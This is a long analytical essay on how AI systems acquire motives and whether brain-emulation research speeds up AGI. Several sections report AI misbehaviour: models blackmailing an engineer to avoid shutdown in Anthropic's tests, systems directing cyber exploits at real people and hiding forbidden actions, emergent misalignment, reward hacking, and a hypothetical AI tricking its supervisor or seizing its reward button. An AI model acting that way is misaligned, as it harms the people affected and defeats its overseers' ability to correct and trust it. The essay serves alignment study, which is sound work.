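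AlphaZero learns to win at chess because it is rewarded for winning, and the same algorithm would become very good at losing if it were rewarded for that instead. Byrnes argues that human intelligence is similarly compatible with very different motives. Some sociopaths found companies or do good science, so a mind can be highly capable without ordinary compassion.

A loving upbringing would not be enough to make up for a machine's lack of social drives. Children absorb their culture selectively. They imitate people they admire and may avoid anything associated with someone they dislike, and Byrnes thinks these preferences come from innate social drives. A machine without such drives could learn exactly what people mean by kindness and use that knowledge to manipulate them.

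Rewarding kindness directly is also difficult. Suppose a supervisor rewards the machine by pressing a button whenever it has been helpful. A machine that wants to help people and one that wants the button pressed will behave identically until they can get a press without helping, either by tricking the supervisor or by taking control of the button. The programmers cannot find out which machine they have by training it longer with the same button.

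Byrnes concludes that a brain-like AGI would by default be callously indifferent to human welfare. His argument makes Bostrom's point about missing safeguards more precise and doesn't rely on messiness, but it assumes that the cortex has no motives of its own. If evolutionary psychologists are right that the cortex contains specialised innate modules, copying it might also copy some human motives, though nobody could say in advance which ones.

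### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes discusses two broad ways to give an AGI its motives. For a controlled AGI, the builders decide what it should want, such as doing what its supervisor asks or designing a better solar cell without dangerous side effects. They then choose rewards and training intended to produce that motive. For a social-instinct AGI, the builders copy the innate mechanisms behind human compassion and respect for norms, and let the machine develop its own aims. Their confidence would come from knowing that a similar process produces many decent people.

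The difficulty with a controlled AGI is connecting a simple reward function to a complicated idea. Programmers can easily write code that rewards a high score in a game. But a concept like human welfare would exist only as a pattern in the part of the machine that learns, and the programmers could not know beforehand where it would form. Byrnes has explored a plan to train the system on human media first, then find the activity that represents human flourishing and make it rewarding. He presents this as a plan for "mediocre" alignment. The machine's concept of flourishing might differ from ours or change as it kept learning, and other desires might compete with its desire for human flourishing.

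Evolution had to solve the same problem. The hypothalamus and brainstem have no innate circuits for office politics or debt, yet people feel spite and sympathy about both. In Byrnes's tentative explanation, the process has several stages:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to simple cues, such as faces.
2. These responses train learned predictors in the amygdala and elsewhere, which come to respond to much more complicated situations.
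3. When someone thinks about another person's anger or pain, the predictors briefly produce a trace of that feeling. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation.
4. The hypothalamus and brainstem detect that the feeling concerns somebody else and respond with a drive such as compassion or spite.

Byrnes calls this a sketch. Neuroscientists have not confirmed that the brain combines these parts as he proposes, and nobody can yet write the result as a reward function.

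Even a complete account of human social instincts would leave engineers with hard choices. They would want compassion without bloodlust or status-seeking, but the same circuits might contribute to all three. Human instincts also normally develop in a human body, at human speed and among other people. Children who grow up without human company are badly affected, and a machine with the same instincts might turn out quite differently from a person. Still, we know much more about the effects of human social instincts than about those of any motive programmers might invent. Byrnes says he has no good plan for brain-like AGI and hopes nobody builds it before somebody has one.

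### Characters learned from text

Language model developers also write reward functions, but they start with a network that has learned to predict human text. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, a network has to keep track of what each knows and wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining therefore teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

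On this view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. In the notation of probability,

P(character | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | character) × P(character)

Suppose the network initially gives a 98 per cent chance that the Assistant is honest and 2 per cent that it is malicious. An honest programmer might secretly put a security flaw into someone's code 1 per cent of the time, and a malicious one 80 per cent. A single example of such code raises the probability of the malicious character to

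(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 62 per cent.

Real training changes a network much more gradually, but Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect like this in 2025. They trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and in unrelated conversations it began to express a desire to harm people. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code. An honest programmer would also write insecure code if asked, so those examples are no longer evidence of malice.

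The same theory accounts for some stranger behaviour. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example from discussions of AI takeover, and it is hard to see how later training could have rewarded it. Studies of the networks' internals also support the theory. Some features are active when people in ordinary text are sycophantic or secretive, and when researchers boost those features, the Assistant behaves in the same way.

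Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. A network might have its own goals and pursue them through the character it plays. But if the theory is roughly right, a trained model starts with motives much more like a human's than those of a brain-like AGI that learned only from rewards. Those motives come from decent people but also from villains, including fictional AIs that turn on their makers.

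### Teaching better reasons

In 2025 Anthropic tested AI models in fictional companies and found that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 models, would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happened and compared ways to prevent it in *Teaching Claude Why*.

Researchers concluded that Claude's misbehaviour in the tests came mainly from a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the tests the model acted on its own and used tools. It therefore seems to have fallen back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI in a dramatic story would do. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

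The team then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They measured how often each copy took a harmful option in three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
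| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In both of the 30-million-token collections, the AI in the examples always refused the harmful action, so the difference came from the reasons it gave. The advice examples are more surprising because the model never faced a dilemma itself. A user described a dilemma, and Claude answered, then rewrote its answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent.

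In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on close imitations of the tests, however, reduced harmful choices in those tests but not the misbehaviour that broader, automated audits measured. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it hides a warning sign without doing much about the underlying problem. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when researchers asked what "Claude" believes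 and what "you" believe. Even Opus 4.5 did this, which suggests that it had not fully adopted the character.

The study is good evidence that developers can shape a model's behaviour in situations they did not train it on. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a model could make good choices in every test for reasons nobody intended. The methods also would not prevent a model from learning to exploit flaws in the rewards it receives later.

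### Whether the training carries over

In December 2026, however, Lindsey, a researcher at the same company, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden. This is consistent with the May study, which found that only some kinds of training carried over, but it suggests that the successes were not typical.

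OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also raises doubts about training on documents. Researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AIs after its main pretraining. The misaligned documents made it behave worse in situations close to those described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, the kind of document made little difference. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains their conflicting results.

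Misbehaviour that developers can already measure may be easier to fix than hidden motives. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods did better than those from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the agents would have nothing to improve if a hidden motive caused no trouble on existing benchmarks.

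Reinforcement learning can also change a model's motives while developers are trying to improve its abilities. It strengthens whatever tendencies accompany high scores, so cheating can become more common in a model's behaviour, much as cheats could spread through a population of copied workers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. If developers could identify the rewards that favour cheating, they could change those rewards before cheating became a habit.

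Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person, though it was a close call. He remained very worried about future models, partly because training on long, open-ended tasks could favour systems that seek power. As developers add more reinforcement learning of this kind, the human characters in the text a model was first trained on may have less influence on its motives.

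### Borrowing safety from the brain

Neuroscience might help with motives on any of these routes. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, start from the observation that people can usually cope with unfamiliar situations and cooperate. The roadmap evaluates eight proposals for transferring such properties to AI:

- copy the way sensory systems cope with unusual inputs
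- train simulated animals on recordings of brain activity and behaviour
- simulate brains in biological detail
- scale up existing mathematical models of human thought
- fine-tune AI systems on brain data
- train AI through a series of environments modelled on evolution
- infer the brain's own loss and reward functions
- use methods from neuroscience to interpret AI systems

The first proposal has the best experimental support. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues reported in 2020 that image-recognition networks became more robust when their first layers imitated the primary visual cortex. The modified networks did 18 per cent better than the originals on a combined test of deliberate attacks and ordinary image damage. Since the roadmap appeared, Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) have trained a model on recordings from the visual cortices of several mice. It predicted how neurons would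 respond to new kinds of images and needed little extra data to work for a new mouse. Such models make it easier to study what makes vision robust.

Early evidence also suggests that brain data can be useful in training. Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva fine-tuned speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models became better at tasks that depend on meaning. But better perception and understanding do not give a system better motives, and a machine that is indifferent to people would be more dangerous if it understood them well.

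The proposal to infer the brain's reward functions is the most relevant to Byrnes's problem, and it faces a mathematical obstacle. One suggested method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from an animal's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Many different reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that an agent's best course of action stays the same if its reward R for moving from situation s to situation s′ becomes

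R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ can assign any number to each situation and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that γ is 0.9, and that Φ is 5 when an animal is in a certain bush and 0 elsewhere. The animal now gets an extra reward of 4.5 for entering the bush, but loses 0.5 for each moment it stays and 5 when it leaves. After discounting, the gains and losses cancel exactly, whether it leaves at once or stays for ever. An observer could not tell from its behaviour whether it had this extra reward.

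Dopamine recordings would not necessarily show which of the two reward functions the animal has. If dopamine neurons signal the prediction error described earlier, the signal will also be the same under both reward functions once learning is complete, because the animal's predictions change just enough to cancel the extra reward. Researchers would need other evidence, such as how the animal behaves in new environments or how the circuits in its steering subsystem are connected. The roadmap suggests combining several methods and describes many of its proposals as embryonic.

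Copying human motives would not guarantee safety even if researchers could identify them. Mineault and colleagues note that people fight wars, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and that choosing an exemplary person to copy raises philosophical problems. They recommend reproducing only the beneficial properties. For motives, this would require knowing which mechanisms produce compassion and whether they can work without the ones that produce spite, which nobody has yet shown even in mice.

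## Whether work on one route speeds up another

Working towards a faithful copy of a decent person could be unsafe even if the copy itself would be a safe kind of AGI. Emulation researchers would learn a great deal about brains before they could copy a person, and people trying to build other kinds of AGI could use what they learned.

### Spillover from emulation

Bostrom said in The Conversation that work on brain emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind. That crude emulation would probably come before one that preserved someone's beliefs and personality. In *Superintelligence*, he ranks neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous route.

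Brain-like AGI would probably come before emulation because it needs only what makes people intelligent, while an emulation has to include whatever makes a person who they are. Someone who worked out how synapses in the cortex change could put that rule into an artificial network with a simple reward, without mapping anyone's memories or finding out how the hypothalamus produces affection.

Byrnes also expects brain-like AGI to come before brain emulation. He thinks researchers cannot tell which biological details a model can leave out until they understand what the circuit does, and by then they could build brain-like AGI. Some supporters of emulation want its findings to be used in other work. Schons, for example, describes emulations as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere".

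AI has gained little from recent neuroscience, but this is weak evidence against Bostrom's prediction because no emulation project has yet got far enough to discover how the cortex learns.

### Two transitions

If emulations came first, somebody might still build another kind of AI later. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives his reasons for thinking this second transition would be less explosive. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have less of an advantage over those trying to control it. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without close rivals. But people would have to survive both transitions, and Bostrom considers the combined effect on risk unclear.

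A calculation with invented probabilities shows how spillover affects this comparison. Suppose that building AI without emulations carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A large emulation programme has a 70 per cent chance of producing brain-like AGI first, which carries a 30 per cent risk. Otherwise emulations arrive, with a 5 per cent risk, and other AI follows, with a 12 per cent risk. The total risk if emulations come first is

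1 − (0.95 × 0.88) = 16.4 per cent

and the total risk of starting the programme is

(0.7 × 30) + (0.3 × 16.4) = 25.9 per cent.

With these numbers, the world is safer if emulations come first, but a programme to develop them increases the overall risk. It would reduce the risk only if the chance of spillover were below about 26 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the programme determines which kind of AGI comes first. If trained AI had a 90 per cent chance of reaching AGI before the programme produced anything, the programme would matter in only a tenth of cases and would add about 0.6 percentage points to the risk instead of 5.9.

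Bostrom thinks the case for promoting emulation is stronger if emulation and AI are likely to arrive at about the same time, or if people are unlikely to work out how to control AI on their own. Current forecasts for human emulation make the first condition hard to meet.

### The case that emulation research does net harm

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) extends Bostrom's concern to almost the whole field. Its author thinks a true emulation would be extremely valuable, because an emulated person could increase their own intelligence and might then prevent an AI catastrophe. But a research programme is much more likely to solve some of the problems than nearly all of them, and the author thinks a partial solution would mainly help AI developers.

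The essay defines partial brain emulation broadly, including a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron and the methods for making one. If researchers could emulate a mouse's brain, AI developers could join many copies of its cortex together and train the result as they train neural networks now. Companies such as Flourish would have the money and the motive to try.

One reader replied that a careful project would start with flies, mice and small primates, and that an emulated mouse would never become superintelligent however long it ran. But the author worries about what other people could build from parts of the emulation. The reader's argument is also weaker for animals closer to humans, since a chimpanzee's cortex would presumably be a better starting point than a mouse's.

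The same reader doubted that a leak would matter, because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without help from neuroscience. The author answered that emulations could outdo AI only if human brains had some important ability that AI still lacked. A successful project would therefore put that ability into a computer, probably well before it had emulated a complete person. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that emulations will outthink AI, but it is less effective against people who want emulations because they trust particular individuals, since a trusted supervisor need not have any ability that AI lacks.

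The essay's other main argument is that researchers cannot measure everything in a brain, so they may use machine learning to fill the gaps, adjusting a flexible model until the whole system behaves properly. Finding a mechanism that works is easier than finding the one a human brain uses, so the result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then become less like one as its non-human learning rules took effect. Each gap filled this way could make the system more capable without making it much more human, and would weaken the claim that it had inherited human values.

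Some projects rely on training from the start. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Such a model might predict brain activity accurately, but that would not show that it had human motives.

How serious the problem is depends on what researchers train the model to do. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting detailed data on small animals, learning to predict neurons' activity from their structure, and then applying the result to larger brains. A model trained this way is fitted to real neurons, so it is much less likely to become a non-human substitute than a model trained on useful behaviour. But nobody knows whether it could capture changes that take hours or days.

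The cost of running an emulation would give its owners another reason to replace parts of it. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the cost at about $40,000 an hour, so owners would want to train a cheaper network to imitate the emulation. The memo's author guesses that a network could learn to imitate the next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident that it could imitate how someone's thoughts and beliefs change over months. A cheap imitation might therefore reproduce a trusted person's manner but not their long-term judgement.

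Emulation researchers could avoid the most dangerous knowledge by leaving long-term learning out of their emulations. Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a minimal brain emulation requires an accurate map, a variety of cell types and at least 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume, but does not list plasticity. According to the net-harm essay, however, a copy that stayed accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model.

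Copies that lasted longer might be useful before anyone had a complete emulation. One reader thought there was more than a 20 per cent chance that people emulated accurately for six months at a time, working in a suitable hierarchy, could "save the world in 5 years". The essay's author did not think this was crazy and guessed that even a month would probably be enough, but also thought that anyone who could emulate a person for six months could probably do so almost indefinitely. If so, these copies would need most of the learning rules that the author wants to keep away from AI developers.

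The author does not think secrecy would solve the problem either. A single closed project would have to keep its methods from spreading for many years while its staff came and went. Even the news that a method worked would encourage others to look for it.

### Mapping the brain's drives

Byrnes shares much of this concern but makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. He argued in 2023 that researchers should understand the steering subsystem before the cortex, preferably long before. If they understood the cortex first, developers would have a learning algorithm capable of AGI without knowing how to give it compassion. He thinks this is the likely outcome at present, because most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, the striatum or the cerebellum.

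He thinks a better map would help much more with the steering subsystem than with the cortex. Like the weights of a trained network, the connections in an adult's cortex record what the person has learned but reveal little about the rule that produced them. Neuroscientists also already have a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and a great many smaller studies.

Most of the innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem have received little attention. A commenter on the net-harm essay who defends connectomics estimates that there are a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons and researchers carefully describe about ten each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map would help researchers choose which groups to study, though it would not reveal which ones produce compassion.

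The commenter also argues that AI developers can build a system that pursues rewards without knowing which rewards would make it kind, so they may not find out on the way to AGI. This is a good reason to fund research on that question separately, provided that it really does reveal little about learning.

Research on the elephantnose fish makes that less certain, because a brain map helped to explain how the fish learns. Maps might eventually help to explain the cortex in the same way. A project could reduce this danger by mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex. But it would then miss many of their connections to the cortex, some of which may be important for social feelings.

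Byrnes thinks emulation might benefit too. If researchers already had a complete map of a human brain when they learned how to build brain-like AGI, they might be able to make an emulation soon afterwards. He does not count on this, because the map might lack essential information about the cells, or a person's memories might be hard to convert into a form that runs well on chips.

### The one-day estimate

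The 2026 memo tries to calculate how much emulation research would speed up AI. Suppose that AGI is T years away, that the world spends S dollars a year on neuroscience relevant to computation, and that neuroscience is responsible for a fraction f of progress in AI. Spending another $100 million on emulation would then bring AGI forward by about

f × ($100 million / (S × T)) × T = f × $100 million / S years.

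The length of the wait, T, cancels out of the estimate because a longer wait makes the $100 million a smaller share of all neuroscience spending but leaves more AI progress for neuroscience to affect. The memo gives three versions of the estimate.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
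| Time by which AGI arrives sooner | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

For the first row, the memo sorts 20 advances in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. Only the original neural network and the convolutional network drew on it heavily, and both date from before 1990. Five had a weak connection, and 13 had none. The memo also notes that companies and governments spend about 50 times more on AI research than on the relevant neuroscience. If neuroscience contributed much more than its 2 per cent share of the money, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not funding it.

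This history is a poor guide to discoveries not yet made. The memo treats that possibility separately and assumes a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience finds a missing principle that speeds up AI by five years. The average gain is then one year per decade, or 10 per cent, which the memo describes as generous.

An average loss of a few days can reflect a small chance of a much larger one. $100 million is about 0.7 per cent of a decade's spending on relevant neuroscience, so on the breakthrough assumption it has a 0.14 per cent chance of being responsible for the discovery. That is about a 1 in 700 chance of losing five years, or 2.6 days on average. Someone who thinks the world badly needs those years may not regard the risk as negligible.

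The calculation also treats money for emulation like typical neuroscience funding, although emulation researchers would look directly for the mechanisms by which neurons compute and change. And $100 million is far too little to pay for a human emulation. If the central estimate grew in proportion to the spending, a $30 billion programme would bring AGI forward by about eight months. That extrapolation is crude, but it shows how the memo and the net-harm essay could both be right. A modest grant would probably do little to speed up AI, but a programme large enough to have a real chance of copying a person might speed it up substantially.

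### How trained AI helps brain mapping

Trained AI has so far helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped AI. After software traced the neurons in a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, a whole human brain would need about 300 billion hours of work. Google's PATHFINDER network reduces this work about 80-fold. If it did as well across a human brain, proofreading would still take roughly 3.8 billion hours, a year's work for nearly two million people, which is far too slow.

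Better AI could remove the remaining proofreading, but other steps would then limit progress. If proofreading accounts for 90 per cent of the cost of a map, making proofreading 80 times cheaper would reduce the total to 10 + 90/80, or about 11 per cent of the original. The map would be about nine times cheaper, and even free proofreading would make it only ten times cheaper.

Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across the whole process of emulating a brain, which has dozens of interdependent steps and needs specialists with years of practice. The memo estimates that even with AGI, researchers would need 3 to 12 months to work out how neurons change, then 2 to 4 months to test a mouse emulation and another 2 to 4 to scan a human brain.

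Anyone looking for the cortex's learning algorithm can also use these tools, so the tools do not give emulation an advantage over brain-like AGI. A company looking for the algorithm could stop as soon as it understood it, while emulation researchers would still have to scan a whole brain.

### Disagreements about facts and about strategy

New brain maps will provide evidence on whether researchers can study the brain's drives without revealing how it learns. If detailed maps of the cortex keep appearing and nobody gets much closer to finding its learning rule, Byrnes's exception for connectomics will look better justified. If the maps quickly lead to better learning algorithms, the net-harm argument will look stronger.

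When trained AI will reach AGI is also a factual question, though people can only forecast the answer. According to the net-harm essay, AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away. The memo's forecast is much shorter. The progress of 2026 favours the shorter forecasts. If they are right, emulation research has little time to help or do harm.

An international halt to AI development would give researchers more time to finish an emulation. The net-harm essay treats emulation research as AGI research that could undermine the halt, because it might produce the algorithms governments were trying to keep out of use. Governments would therefore have to consider more than the emulation's safety when deciding whether the halt should cover neuroscience.

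People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about how much time to give up for a better chance of making AGI safe. As a rough illustration, the net-harm essay opposes shortening a 30-year pause by two years to gain a 0.1 per cent chance of solving alignment within ten years. The commenter who defends connectomics thinks AGI will come eventually because nobody can prevent basic research everywhere. The commenter also thinks alignment research takes many years and should start now, even if it carries a small risk of speeding up AI.

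The essay's author and the commenter also disagree about how far to trust such judgements. The essay's author says that earlier safety researchers accepted a little acceleration in return for expected safety benefits, often with bad results, and that funders could not tell which projects would do harm. The commenter replies that past mistakes are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, but not to reject them all. So a funder might find Byrnes's account of the hypothalamus convincing and still refuse to pay for a map.
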